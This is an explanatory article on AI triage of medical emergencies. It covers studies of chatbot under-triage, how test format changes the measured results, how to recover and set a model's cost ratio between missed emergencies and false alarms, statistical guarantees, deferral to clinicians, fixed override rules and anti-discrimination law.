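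A relative's remark can reasonably change the estimated probability of an emergency, because the relative may have seen the patient eating and talking normally. The remark is no reason to change how much a missed emergency counts relative to a false alarm. Even a small change in the estimated probability can alter the advice given to patients near a threshold.

ChatGPT Health has a separate safeguard, a banner with a suicide crisis line, which failed in a way that no weighting of missed emergencies against false alarms could explain. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the banner on seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, and it appeared in 41 of 224 responses. For one patient who had identified a method, it appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette gave only symptoms and in none when it included normal laboratory results.

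OpenAI told Digital Health that the study did not reflect how people typically use the service. That is a fair objection to the study's format, but real use may not be safer. In *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*, Sumant Ranji, a patient-safety physician at the University of California, San Francisco, discusses a trial in which language models gave accurate advice on medical scenarios on their own but did far worse when members of the public described the scenarios to them. The users left out information or misread the answers. Lowering the referral threshold would compensate for only some of these errors.

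### Four vignettes and the form of the answer

The 52% figure is based on very few cases. The 64 emergency responses came from four vignettes about asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. One of the journal's reviewers also objected that the model had not really undergone 960 separate tests, because the variations in race, gender and circumstances hardly changed the overall results.

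*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on the original vignettes, varying the presentation of each case and the required answer format. It used one basic version of each vignette instead of all 16 versions.

| Presentation of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
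|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | One of four letters, with an explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording without the answer instructions | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | One letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy changed little, while under-triage of the emergencies ranged from 17% to 50%. Two language models had sorted the free-text answers into the four categories, and they classed the answer in every missed emergency as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The answers were more urgent than that. For the diabetic patient without test results, the answers typically advised checking glucose and ketones at once, being seen the same day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not measure them. About 60% of all free-text answers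 were conditional in this way. A person using a chatbot could reply with the readings, but the test ended after one message.

The direction of the effect also varies. In an earlier experiment with their own cases, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 an asthma case 25 times in each format. It recommended emergency care in 4 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. A developer could therefore make the same model look safe or dangerous by choosing the test format.

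This is a strong reason not to treat 52% as the rate at which chatbots miss emergencies. It does not rule out a fault in ChatGPT Health, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test because OpenAI did not offer it in their region. On the original prompt for the asthma patient with test results, the six models they tested recommended the emergency department in all 12 answers. ChatGPT Health recommended waiting on the same prompt and in 13 of the case's 16 variants. The six models were mostly newer and larger than the one behind ChatGPT Health, but the comparison still suggests that the fault was not only in the test. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also acknowledge that their design cannot separate a change in a model's advice from a change in how the advice was scored.

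People have to agree on what counts as an emergency before they can decide how much missing one should matter. Three physicians in the original study decided that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department immediately, but the physician who audited the results did not agree.

### Recovering a model's cost ratio

A model may miss many emergencies because it fails to recognise danger, or because it recognises danger but sets too high a threshold for recommending emergency care. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations by reusing the cases from the ChatGPT Health test. They tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each at three levels of reasoning, for a total of 18 configurations.

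For each case, the researchers asked a model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care. They asked in a separate conversation whether the patient should go to the emergency room now, so that one answer could not influence the other. Neither question mentioned costs.

They then fitted a logistic curve to show how the chance of a "yes" rises with the model's own estimate. The model's threshold is the estimate at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and it determines the cost ratio. If the threshold is about 20%, for instance, the ratio is about 0.8/0.2 = 4. In most configurations, the recovered threshold correctly predicted between 80% and 100% of the decisions, so a single ratio describes these models fairly well. The method requires neither access to a model's inner workings nor correct answers to compare with, so a hospital could use it on a product before buying it.

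Without instructions, the models' ratios favoured safety, some moderately and others strongly. The ratios also differed between reasoning levels of the same model. A hospital that switched to a faster setting to save money could therefore change how much a missed emergency counts without realising it.

With high reasoning, the four models that Yamin and colleagues compared most closely ranked patients very well, with AUCs between 0.95 and 0.99. By default, the three that were not related to ChatGPT Health caught between 94% and 100% of the emergencies and referred between 12% and 28% of the other patients. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% and referred about 10%. Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage came from an implicit preference against unnecessary referrals, and only part from an inability to tell who was in danger.

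The evidence for this is weaker than the AUCs make it look. The 64 emergencies in the main analysis come from the same four vignettes that Fraile Navarro and colleagues criticised. In a larger analysis of 1,248 cases, including 640 emergencies from 40 vignettes, the AUCs fell to between 0.88 and 0.94. Those values are still good, but for most of the 40 vignettes the physicians had been unsure whether the patient needed an emergency department. Yamin and colleagues also asked a yes-or-no question, whereas the original test offered four answers, and changing the format can alter the results.

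Another result doesn't fit their explanation well. GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health, leaned towards safety by default, given its own probability estimates. Such a model can still miss emergencies if those estimates are too low, and most of the models in the study were poorly calibrated. A low cost ratio and low probability estimates would harm patients in the same way, but a developer who corrected the wrong one would not fix the problem.

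Yamin and colleagues also found that ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same rate of unnecessary referrals. No choice of cost ratio can close this gap. They could not find out why it exists because they could not reproduce the product. The version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer publicly available, and OpenAI has not disclosed its standing instructions, safeguards or exact configuration. The study by Yamin and colleagues is therefore good evidence of how such models can behave, but only indirect evidence of why this service failed.

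### Steering a model by stating the costs

Yamin and colleagues next told the models in plain language how much a missed emergency should count relative to an unnecessary referral. They used seven ratios, ranging from a hundredth as much to a hundred times as much. Then they recovered each model's ratio again to see how closely it matched the instruction.

With reasoning switched on, the OpenAI and DeepSeek models followed the stated ratio closely across most of the range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to count a missed emergency as five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. Lowering a threshold normally produces more unnecessary referrals, so this result suggests that the default decisions had made poor use of the model's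 own estimates. In the larger set of cases, the gain was roughly 30%, with slightly more unnecessary referrals.

Other configurations responded weakly. Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models stayed within a narrow range of thresholds whatever the instruction. Their ratios remained high, so a clinic that asked them to refer fewer people would have got about as many referrals as before. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction at every reasoning level, but by less than instructed, especially at the extremes. The second failure is more dangerous for a hospital that wants great caution, because a model told to use a ratio of 100 would apply a lower one.

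Alternatively, the hospital can take the decision away from the language model. Clinicians review a modest number of local cases and choose how many false alarms one missed emergency should count as. The hospital then finds the threshold on the model's probabilities that would have produced the lowest total of false alarms and missed emergencies in those cases, weighted by that ratio. For new patients, the model supplies only a probability, and a line of ordinary code compares it with the threshold. This also corrects for probabilities that are consistently too high or too low, because the hospital sets the threshold using either what happened to the reviewed patients or the clinicians' judgement of what they needed.

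For a system that acts alone, an external threshold is a better limit than an instruction in the prompt, because code applies the threshold to every patient in the same way, while the model may not fully follow the instruction. The threshold still depends on the model ranking patients well and its probabilities keeping the same meaning, so the hospital has to set the threshold again after the model is updated or the hospital's patients change markedly. A hospital needs further tests if it wants statistical proof that misses will stay below a promised rate.

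### A city hospital and a remote clinic

Yamin and colleagues argue that no single ratio of harms is right everywhere, and that a crowded city emergency department and a remote clinic could reasonably use different ones. Suppose that in a quiet suburban hospital a missed emergency does 10 units of harm and an unnecessary referral does 1, so the ratio, R, is 10. The system refers the woman with a 12% risk. In a crowded city hospital, an unnecessary referral does 2 units of harm because it also delays people who are already waiting. R falls to 5, and the system does not refer her.

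For a remote clinic, both harms are larger. A missed emergency might do 30 units of harm, because the nearest hospital is four hours away and a patient who deteriorates overnight may not reach it in time. An unnecessary referral might do 3, because the patient spends a day travelling and may lose wages. R is then 10, as in the suburb. But if the referral also takes away the district's only ambulance for a day, its harm might be 6 units, and R would be 5, as in the city. So remoteness alone does not show whether the ratio should be high or low.

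Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026), in *IyawoBench v2.0*, tested how much such local differences matter when a clinic chooses a model. They work for Iyawo Health, which provides clinical AI to Nigerian health centres. For each of 200 invented patients with feverish illnesses such as malaria and pneumonia, the model must choose between treating the patient at the clinic, referring them today and referring them immediately. A single ratio is not enough for three possible answers, so Gabriel and Olawuyi use a table that gives each kind of mistake a penalty. In their balanced table, the penalty is 20 for treating an emergency at the clinic, 8 for referring it today instead of immediately, and 3 for sending a mild case to hospital immediately.

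Two other tables cover places where hospitals have plenty of room and places where they are nearly full. Each of the three tables favoured a different model. Where hospitals had room, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest average penalty of the three models, at 0.91 per patient, but a rule that sent everyone to hospital immediately did better, at 0.70. Where hospitals were nearly full, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had the lowest penalty, at 1.31, barely better than the 1.33 for a rule that referred everyone the same day. The balanced table narrowly favoured the larger Llama 3.3 70B, at 1.86 to Claude's 1.91.

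Llama 3.1 8B gave 77 of the 100 emergencies a same-day referral when they needed an immediate one. It had scored 100% on the company's earlier safety measure, which counted any referral as safe. A table of error penalties that ranks this model first probably penalizes delay too little. Half of the test's patients were emergencies, far more than a clinic would normally see, so the test also exaggerates the effect of missed emergencies. But it shows that calling one model the best at triage means little without stating the penalties used to rank the models.

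Letting a crowded hospital use a lower ratio also conflicts with the Emergency Nurses Association's rule that a patient's triage level should not depend on how full the department is. A hospital can partly answer this objection by setting one ratio in advance for all its patients, explaining its reasons and keeping the ratio the same on busy nights. This is different from pressing a nurse to downgrade a particular patient. But a ratio chosen to suit a permanent staff shortage still leads to missed emergencies, which managers are less likely to notice than a full waiting room. Ranking patients when there is not enough care for all of them raises separate legal questions.

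### Who should choose the ratio

Developers set a default for how much a missed emergency counts, even if they don't mean to, and for a chatbot that people use at home there may be no hospital to change it. They can also test a model on far more cases than any clinic could. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians in 60 countries who review example answers and define what a good one looks like. OpenAI uses their judgements to evaluate its models, and reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, missed fewer warning signs and necessary referrals than physicians or its older models did.

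Triage judgements implicitly weigh a missed emergency against an unnecessary referral, but outsiders cannot see the weights. A system could miss fewer warning signs because it recognises them better or because it refers patients at a lower threshold, and only the rate of unnecessary referrals would show which. A single default also has to suit both someone who lives five minutes from a hospital and someone five hours away.

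Hospitals know how many patients they can see and how long an unnecessary referral makes others wait. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (2025) describes a programme called PREDICT, whose staff show the clinical team how many alerts a model would have produced at several thresholds, how many of those would have been correct, and what share of real cases it would have caught. The team then chooses a threshold. This is much better than accepting a default, because the people who will respond to the alerts decide how many they can act on. But if a team can handle ten alerts a day and picks the threshold that produces ten, its workload has determined how much a missed case counts relative to a false alarm, and nobody has asked whether a missed case should count for more.

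A regulator or other public body can set a ratio publicly, for everyone. England has done something close to this for cancer. NICE's guideline *Suspected cancer* (2015, last updated in April 2026) lists the symptoms that justify an urgent referral by a family doctor. Few recommendations in the previous guideline had applied to symptoms with a cancer risk below 5%. After weighing the clinical harms and financial costs, NICE based most of the new recommendations on a 3% risk. By the formula above, the change from 5% to 3% raises R from 19 to about 32. Patients, doctors and taxpayers can see and dispute the number, and a patient's chance of referral depends less on which doctor they see. However, a national figure can't reflect a particular hospital's queue, and the guideline isn't mandatory.

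The argument for letting patients choose is that they suffer the consequences. Birch, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values*, object to decision thresholds built into diagnostic AI, because patients differ in how they weigh a missed disease against a false alarm. One person with an ambiguous scan would accept an unnecessary procedure rather than risk missing a cancer, while another would take that risk, so a threshold fixed by the developer overrides at least one of their preferences.

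This argument is very strong for a scan but weaker for triage. A patient who has an unnecessary biopsy bears most of the harm herself, but when she makes an unnecessary visit to a crowded emergency department, other patients bear much of it. Few people in severe pain could say how much worse a missed emergency would be than an unnecessary visit, and Wynants and colleagues note that emergency medicine leaves little room for deliberation.

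These arguments support dividing the decision between a public body and individual hospitals. The public body could set a minimum ratio, and any system using a lower one would need a clinician's approval for each patient. Each hospital could choose and publish its own ratio, at or above the minimum. Developers would have to show how many emergencies their system misses, and how many people it refers unnecessarily, across the range of ratios that hospitals may choose. For software used at home without a hospital, the developer would state its default ratio and keep to the same minimum. Nobody has tried this for emergency triage, and agreeing on the minimum would be hard because it would put an official number on how much a missed heart attack matters.

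Patients would still have a say in their own care. If the software tells the woman with nausea that about one in eight people with her symptoms need emergency care, she can decide to go in even though that risk is below the hospital's threshold of 16.7%. If her husband types that she always makes a fuss, the software should not raise the threshold for her.

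## Testing the limits and building in fixed rules

A hospital that has chosen its cost ratio still does not know how many emergencies the system will miss. Before release, a developer can set a limit, such as under-triaging fewer than 1% of emergencies, and test whether the system meets it on past patients with known outcomes. How much the test can show depends mostly on how many emergencies it includes.

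### How many emergencies a test needs

A system that misses 1% of emergencies has a 0.99^n chance of catching all of n independent emergencies. That chance is 37% for 100 emergencies and just under 5% for 299. A developer whose system misses none of 299 emergencies can therefore state with 95% confidence that its miss rate is under 1%, because a system with a higher miss rate would do this well less than 5% of the time. More generally, if a system misses no emergencies in a test, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of emergencies tested.

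If 5% of visits are emergencies, finding 299 of them means reviewing about 6,000 records. Even a system that misses only 0.5% of emergencies, half the ceiling, would also fail the test about 78% of the time by missing at least one of the 299. Allowing one miss raises the number of emergencies needed to 473. A developer should therefore plan a larger test and set the permitted number of misses beforehand.

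A small test can prove little, as a study from May 2026 shows. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) had six language models sort 300 messages sent to an online doctor service into four categories: self-care, a routine appointment, review by a clinician within 24 to 48 hours, and emergency care. Only 26 messages were emergencies, even though the researchers had searched for emergency-related words when they chose the sample.

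The four leading models never placed an emergency two or more categories too low. Zhou and Li report a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 0% for this rate of severe under-triage, though they warn that the zero does not guarantee safety. They calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing new samples from the same 26 cases, and because none of those cases contains such an error, no new sample can contain one either. By the formula above, no misses in 26 cases rules out only rates above about 11%.

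The figure of zero also applies only to the worst errors. The best of the four models sent 17 of the 26 emergencies (65%) to emergency care and the other nine to a clinician within 24 to 48 hours. Its error rate is far above a 1% ceiling on all under-triage.

A larger sample can mislead when its cases are not independent. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) collected 415 responses to psychiatric emergencies, of which 23 (5.5%) rated the urgency too low. If these were 415 separate emergencies, the true rate would plausibly lie between about 3.5% and 8%. The paper's interval is 1.8% to 15.9%, because all 15 chatbots responded to the same 28 emergencies. For any one chatbot, a perfect score on those emergencies would have ruled out only error rates above 10%. The test of ChatGPT Health had the same weakness, because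 its 64 emergency responses came from four vignettes.

Choosing which version to release after seeing the test results also weakens the proof. Zhou and Li compared 18 combinations of model and prompt. A developer who tried 18 versions and released one because it had a perfect score would have had 18 chances to get that score by luck. The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% risk of a false pass by 18, which raises the required number of emergencies from 299 to 586.

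### A share of whom?

A ceiling can apply to the share of emergencies that the system misses or to the share of emergencies among the people it tells to wait, and these can be very different. In the earlier example of 10,000 visits with 500 emergencies, a threshold that caught 80% of the emergencies left about 7,530 people waiting, 100 of whom had emergencies. The developer could truthfully advertise that only 1.3% of the people told to wait had an emergency, even though the system missed 20% of all emergencies.

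Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, encountered this difference with alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heart rhythm. Their software keeps an alarm, silences it or defers it to staff, and they limit the share of silenced alarms that are genuine. With a limit of 5%, the software silenced a genuine alarm in 105 of 4,323 tests (2.4%). Doubling the limit to 10% raised this to 690 tests (16%), because the software silenced far more alarms overall. A hospital should therefore ask for a limit on the share of emergencies missed, because that share is the risk to a patient having an emergency.

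Syed and Yasaei also show that strict limits can be hard to certify. They had more than 1,500 alarms to calibrate each version of the software, but they searched through 885 combinations of settings and corrected for all of them. They could not certify a 2% limit in any of the 15 runs in the main set. They attribute almost all such failures to a shortage of data, not to a weak model.

### Conformal risk control

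A developer can also use past emergencies to set the referral threshold itself. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, gave a general method for this, and *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024) applies it to the nodules that software misses on lung scans. In triage it would work like this:

1. Collect n past emergencies that the developer did not use to train the model. These are the calibration cases.
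2. Record the model's estimated probability of an emergency for each one.
3. Choose the ceiling, α.
4. Start with a threshold so low that the system refers everyone, then raise it and count how many of the n emergencies it now misses.
5. Stop at the highest threshold that still satisfies

n/(n + 1) × R + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

Here R is the share of calibration cases that the system misses at that threshold. B is the largest possible loss from one case, which is 1 because a missed emergency counts as 1 and any other outcome as 0. If the system misses m of the n calibration cases, the condition simplifies to (m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

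With 500 emergencies and a 2% ceiling, (m + 1)/501 must be at most 0.02, so m + 1 can be at most 10.02 and the system may miss at most 9 emergencies. The developer sorts the 500 probabilities and sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest. If that is 4%, the system sends everyone at 4% or above to emergency care. The number of unnecessary referrals depends on how well the model ranks patients, and the method does not limit it.

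The extra 1 in the formula stands for the next patient. When her emergency is added to the 500, her probability is equally likely to hold any rank among the 501. The system misses her only if her probability is among the ten lowest, and the chance of that is 10/501, just under 2%.

This argument requires no assumption about how the model works or how its probabilities are distributed. It does require that the cases be exchangeable, meaning that the new patient could just as well have been one of the calibration cases, and that more caution never add a miss. The share of emergencies missed meets the second condition, because lowering the threshold can only catch more of them. But the share of genuine alarms among silenced ones can rise or fall as the threshold moves, so Syed and Yasaei had to use a different method.

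### An average is not a confidence statement

The 2% in this guarantee is an average over all the sets of 500 emergencies that the developer might have collected, but the developer collects only one. About 46% of such sets would give a threshold with a true miss rate above 2%, and one in twenty would give a rate above roughly 3.1%. Angelopoulos and colleagues saw this spread when they used the method to find gut polyps in images, with a ceiling of 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits must have exceeded the ceiling.

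A developer who wants 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below 2% has to set the threshold lower, so that the system misses at most 4 of the 500.

| Ceiling | Emergencies needed with no misses: 95% confidence | Emergencies needed with no misses: average guarantee | Misses allowed in 500: 95% confidence | Misses allowed in 500: average guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 19 | 16 | 24 |
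| 2% | 149 | 49 | 4 | 9 |
| 1% | 299 | 99 | 1 | 4 |

For a system that acts alone, the confidence statement seems the better requirement, because a hospital uses one threshold on all its patients. If that threshold is unsafe, those patients are not protected by the fact that other thresholds would have been safer on average.

Both kinds of guarantee can also hide a group that does much worse than the rest. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) used surgical videos to study software that had to confirm that a surgeon had reached a safe view before cutting. With a 10% limit on false confirmations, the overall rate was almost exactly 10%, but it was between 17% and 21% for videos on which experts disagreed. Adding a separate limit for the disputed videos protected them, but the share of safe views that one version of the software confirmed in time fell from 33.2% to 10.7%. A triage developer would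 face the same trade-off in setting separate limits for groups such as older patients or people with vague symptoms.

### When the patients change

Suppose that 450 of the 500 calibration emergencies had typical symptoms and the system missed 4 of them, while the other 50 had vague symptoms and it missed 5. The overall miss rate is 1.8%, which is within the 2% ceiling. Then a large retirement community opens nearby, and the share of emergencies with vague symptoms rises from 10% to 40%. If the miss rate within each group stays the same, the overall rate rises to about 4.5%, even though the model and threshold haven't changed.

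Neither guarantee holds if the mix of patients changes. Conformal risk control requires the next patient to resemble the calibration cases, and the 299-case test requires future patients to resemble those in the test. If the hospital knows how the mix has changed, it can correct conformal risk control by weighting the calibration cases, as Angelopoulos and colleagues show. Here each vague case would have a weight of four and each typical case a weight of two-thirds, which would require a lower threshold. This correction works only if the same symptoms still indicate an emergency as often as before.

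For a change of unknown size, they offer only a bound on the miss rate. The bound adds up the differences between the new patient's population and the population of each calibration case. With 500 cases, a difference of 0.1 percentage points per case would allow a miss rate of 52%. In practice, the hospital has to recalibrate, and it needs conditions for suspending the system in the meantime.

Sometimes the mismatch exists before release. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, started with about 117,600 visits to a children's emergency department and tested their models on 353. They kept only visits with complete notes, valid vital signs and a recorded medical history. This allows a fair comparison between models, but the researchers acknowledge that it favours well-documented cases and does not represent routine use.

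The form of the information also affects how well a model triages. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, gave six language models either a complete triage record or a growing transcript of a nurse talking to the patient. All six agreed less with the correct triage level when they read the transcript, and reading more of it hardly helped. Their answers depended almost entirely on the first four turns, in which the patient explains why she has come. A developer who calibrates a system on finished records therefore cannot assume the guarantee holds for a chatbot that interviews patients.

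The software in use must also match the software the developer tested. The triage service in *KinyaMed* (2026) does not start if it cannot apply the recorded thresholds and settings exactly. Its developers added this check after finding two such mismatches in their own system.

### Deferral and its cost

A system can keep its miss rate down by deferring patients to clinicians. If it defers every patient, it misses nobody, but clinicians do all the work. A miss rate therefore means little unless the developer also reports the share of patients deferred.

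*ConfTriage* (Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues, August 2026) measured this trade-off for lung nodules. A language model reads a written description of a nodule and judges whether it is malignant. The researchers then use past cases to rescale the model's stated confidence and improve its calibration. If the rescaled probability of cancer is between 22% and 78%, the case is deferred to a specialist system. The combined system deferred 23.5% of 955 nodules and reached an accuracy of 86.9%, compared with 83.0% for the best language model alone and 85.1% for the specialist system.

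Rescaling paid off. With the model's raw confidence, the system would have deferred 34.6% of the nodules for almost the same performance.

But the specialist that took over was another AI model, so Islam and colleagues did not measure any clinician's time. If an emergency department with 200 patients a day deferred the same share, nurses would review 47 patients. At two minutes each, that would take about an hour and a half, compared with 6 hours and 40 minutes for reviewing everyone. But deferred patients are the difficult ones, and at six minutes each they would take 4 hours and 42 minutes, which would eliminate much of the time saved.

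The study's formal guarantee is weak, mainly because the test sets were small. With 95% confidence, the total error rate is at most the observed rate plus √(ln 20 / 2n) for n nodules. Each test set had 191 nodules, which adds 8.9 percentage points. The worst set had an observed error rate of 16.8%, so its upper bound is 25.6%. Even that bound is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the deferral range using predictions on the same nodules. The guarantee also counts false alarms and missed cancers together, so it sets no separate limit on missed cancers.

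A triage system should also set its deferral range around its own referral threshold rather than copy the range from 22% to 78%. That range is centered on 50%, which suits a task in which both errors are equally bad. If the referral threshold is 9.1%, the doubtful patients are those near 9.1%, and a sensible range might run from 4% to 20%. The woman with nausea, at 12%, would then go to a nurse. She should keep a high place in the queue until the nurse is free, so that the deferral does not delay her care.

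Disagreement between two models could also trigger human review. Zhou and Li simulated a system that accepts an answer when two models agree and otherwise sends the message to a person. Depending on the pair, it would have sent 32% to 43% of the messages to people, and the answers it accepted were right only 54% to 60% of the time. When both models chose review within 24 to 48 hours, they were right about a quarter of the time. Srirag and colleagues likewise found that models agreed with one another more than with the correct level, so this trigger would miss cases where both models make the same mistake.

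*Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rules, includes triage systems that send unclear cases to a person. It notes that no one has yet measured the effect of this step separately, and recommends reporting the share of cases sent to a person, the accuracy of the remaining decisions and the cost of each.

### Whether confidence gives a warning

Deferral based on confidence works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Weilnhammer and colleagues asked their 15 chatbots to rate their confidence in each psychiatric case. In all 23 responses that under-triaged an emergency, the confidence rating was high.

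The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 errors, but they also did so in 95.6% of all responses. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy and the responses were independent, all 23 errors would still come with high confidence about a third of the time. The result therefore does not show that the chatbots were especially sure of their worst mistakes. The more basic problem is that the confidence rating almost never varied, so it could not separate good answers from bad ones. A rule that deferred every response with less than high confidence would have sent about 73 cases to clinicians and caught none of the 23 errors.

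Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *ELICITED*, found a more hopeful sign in two newer models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, which were less confident when they severely under-triaged a patient than when they answered correctly. The researchers built triage conversations from real emergency department records and asked each model to score all five levels of the Emergency Severity Index, which measures confidence more finely than a word such as "high". They defined severe under-triage as assigning level 4 or 5 to a patient whom the nurse had put at level 1 or 2. Most models with enough of these errors to compare were about as confident in them as in their correct answers, or more so.

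This makes confidence worth testing as a trigger, but not yet reliable enough to be a safeguard. Even if average confidence is lower for errors, many errors can still fall above any workable cut-off. Errors are also measured against the nurse's level, which can itself be wrong. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 still chose a less urgent level than the nurse for 37% and 41% of patients respectively, though mostly by smaller margins.

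A developer can check whether a model's confidence is a useful signal by testing it on cases with known answers. Deferring a random 20% of cases would remove about 20% of the missed emergencies, so the signal is useful if deferring the least confident 20% removes far more, such as 70%. The check has to measure missed emergencies specifically, because a model's confidence may be appropriately low when it is wrong about a sprained ankle but still high when it misses a heart attack.

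Letting the model decide when it has heard enough seems no safer. Srirag and colleagues let models and three emergency clinicians either assign a triage level or wait for more of the conversation. Most models assigned a level after a quarter or half of the remaining conversation, while the clinicians tended to wait longer. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the correct level and 0 is no better than chance, the clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.94 and the best model scored 0.295.

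### Fixed rules that override the model

A model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer, so developers also add rules that apply regardless of its output. The vital-sign limits in question D of the Emergency Severity Index are obvious candidates. A developer could prevent the system from assigning any adult outside those limits a less urgent level than 2 until a nurse has reviewed the case. If the model put the woman with nausea at level 4, the rule would block that decision because her heart rate is 108.

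The rule is easy to test and works the same way every time. But it would miss a patient whose heart attack leaves her pulse and breathing normal, or one whose medication slows her heart. It would also take up nurses' time by deferring many patients who are merely feverish, anxious or in pain. A missing reading has to count as a reason to defer, because otherwise the least examined patients would pass most easily, and patients assessed by phone may have no readings.

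Rules for remote triage therefore have to work on symptoms. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) describes 231 rules written by clinicians. Of these, 141 apply to a symptom whatever the patient's circumstances, and 90 require a second symptom or a particular context. For example, leg pain during pregnancy counts as an emergency if there is also swelling and redness, and leg swelling after the birth counts if the woman has chest pain or trouble breathing. Anyone can read and dispute such a rule, which is impossible with a language model's weights. The rules are meant to cover only the emergencies that the programme supports.

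Before a rule can apply, the software has to recognise the symptom. *MATRI* (2026), a maternal health assistant, searches messages for fixed patterns such as "chest pain" and "can't breathe". If a woman writes that something heavy is sitting on her ribs, her message would not match either phrase. A simple search for "chest pain" would also match "no chest pain". Its developers sensibly tested the safety rules separately in three languages, because a list of phrases that works in one language can fail in another.

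*Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026) describes fixed triggers that send reports of life-threatening symptoms straight to a clinician. These triggers can respond only to symptoms the software has recognised, so the paper goes too far in saying that they protect patients however they phrase their messages.

A system handles varied wording better when a language model extracts the symptoms and ordinary code applies the rules. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) uses this approach for mental health chatbots. The code always gives the same result for the same facts, but the model may get the facts wrong. The researchers also gave a language model the text of the rules and had it judge conversations directly. In 36 conversations where a mention of self-harm was the only reason to apply one rule, the code applied it and the language model did not. This difference doesn't show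 which was right, but a reviewer can check the fact that triggered the rule.

Another kind of rule lets the software raise the urgency level a nurse has assigned but never lower it. *KinyaMed* places a similar restriction on its own rules, which run before the model and can only raise urgency. The database rejects any record in which these rules have lowered it, so a programming mistake elsewhere cannot get around the restriction. The service also never tells patients that they can wait. According to its developers, however, the rules currently change nothing in practice.

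Banning software from rating a patient as less urgent than the nurse did would not help a patient whose urgency both underestimate. It would also stop the software from correcting over-triage, which was far more common than under-triage in the Kaiser Permanente study. Some of the benefit that Taylor and colleagues reported would be lost, since stays became shorter as nurses moved more patients to levels 4 and 5. The ban has no effect when software assigns the first level, as a chatbot used at home does.

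A fixed rule adds protection only if it catches emergencies that the model misses. Suppose a model misses 5% of emergencies and a set of rules catches 40% of all emergencies. If the two fail independently, together they miss 3%. If the rules catch only obvious cases that the model already catches, together they still miss 5%. The psychiatric study suggests that this overlap is a real danger. In the cases they under-triaged, the chatbots often identified severe deterioration but assigned a lower urgency because there was no active suicidal intent or current violence. A fixed rule that looked for suicidal intent or violence would have missed the same people. Developers should therefore run the ceiling test on the complete system and again with the rules switched off, to see which emergencies only the rules catch.

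## Grounds on which the law forbids ranking patients

Discrimination law and the law of war restrict the reasons for ranking patients, so they limit both the inputs a triage system may use and the outcome it may predict. These limits apply even to an accurate system. If two people need the last ventilator and the software places one of them second because she has an intellectual disability, it is no defence that the system catches 99% of emergencies.

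### Section 1557 and the inputs of a triage tool

Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act of 2010 prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, as nearly all hospitals do. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied this prohibition to software in a rule called *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, 45 CFR 92.210. According to the National Law Review, officials took up the subject after learning of possible bias in how states used AI in their pandemic plans for rationing care.

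The rule forbids hospitals from discriminating through such a tool. Since May 2025, it has also required them to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use inputs that measure any of the six traits and, under paragraph (c), to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

*Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) defines a tool as anything, automated or not, that a hospital uses to support clinical decision-making. Both a language model and the Emergency Severity Index on a laminated card therefore count as tools. Section 1557 prohibits discrimination in all of a hospital's care, with or without a tool, so a hospital would have a weak defense if it argued that an A3 system makes decisions itself rather than supporting them.

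The law bans no input outright. The triage tool that Taylor and colleagues studied uses age and sex, so a hospital that uses it must examine it, but removing age would be a poor remedy. A 62-year-old with nausea is more likely to be having a heart attack than a 22-year-old, and a model that could not tell them apart would miss more emergencies among older people. The American Hospital Association asked HHS in 2022 not to deter useful algorithms excessively, and the law's "reasonable efforts" wording allows for that.

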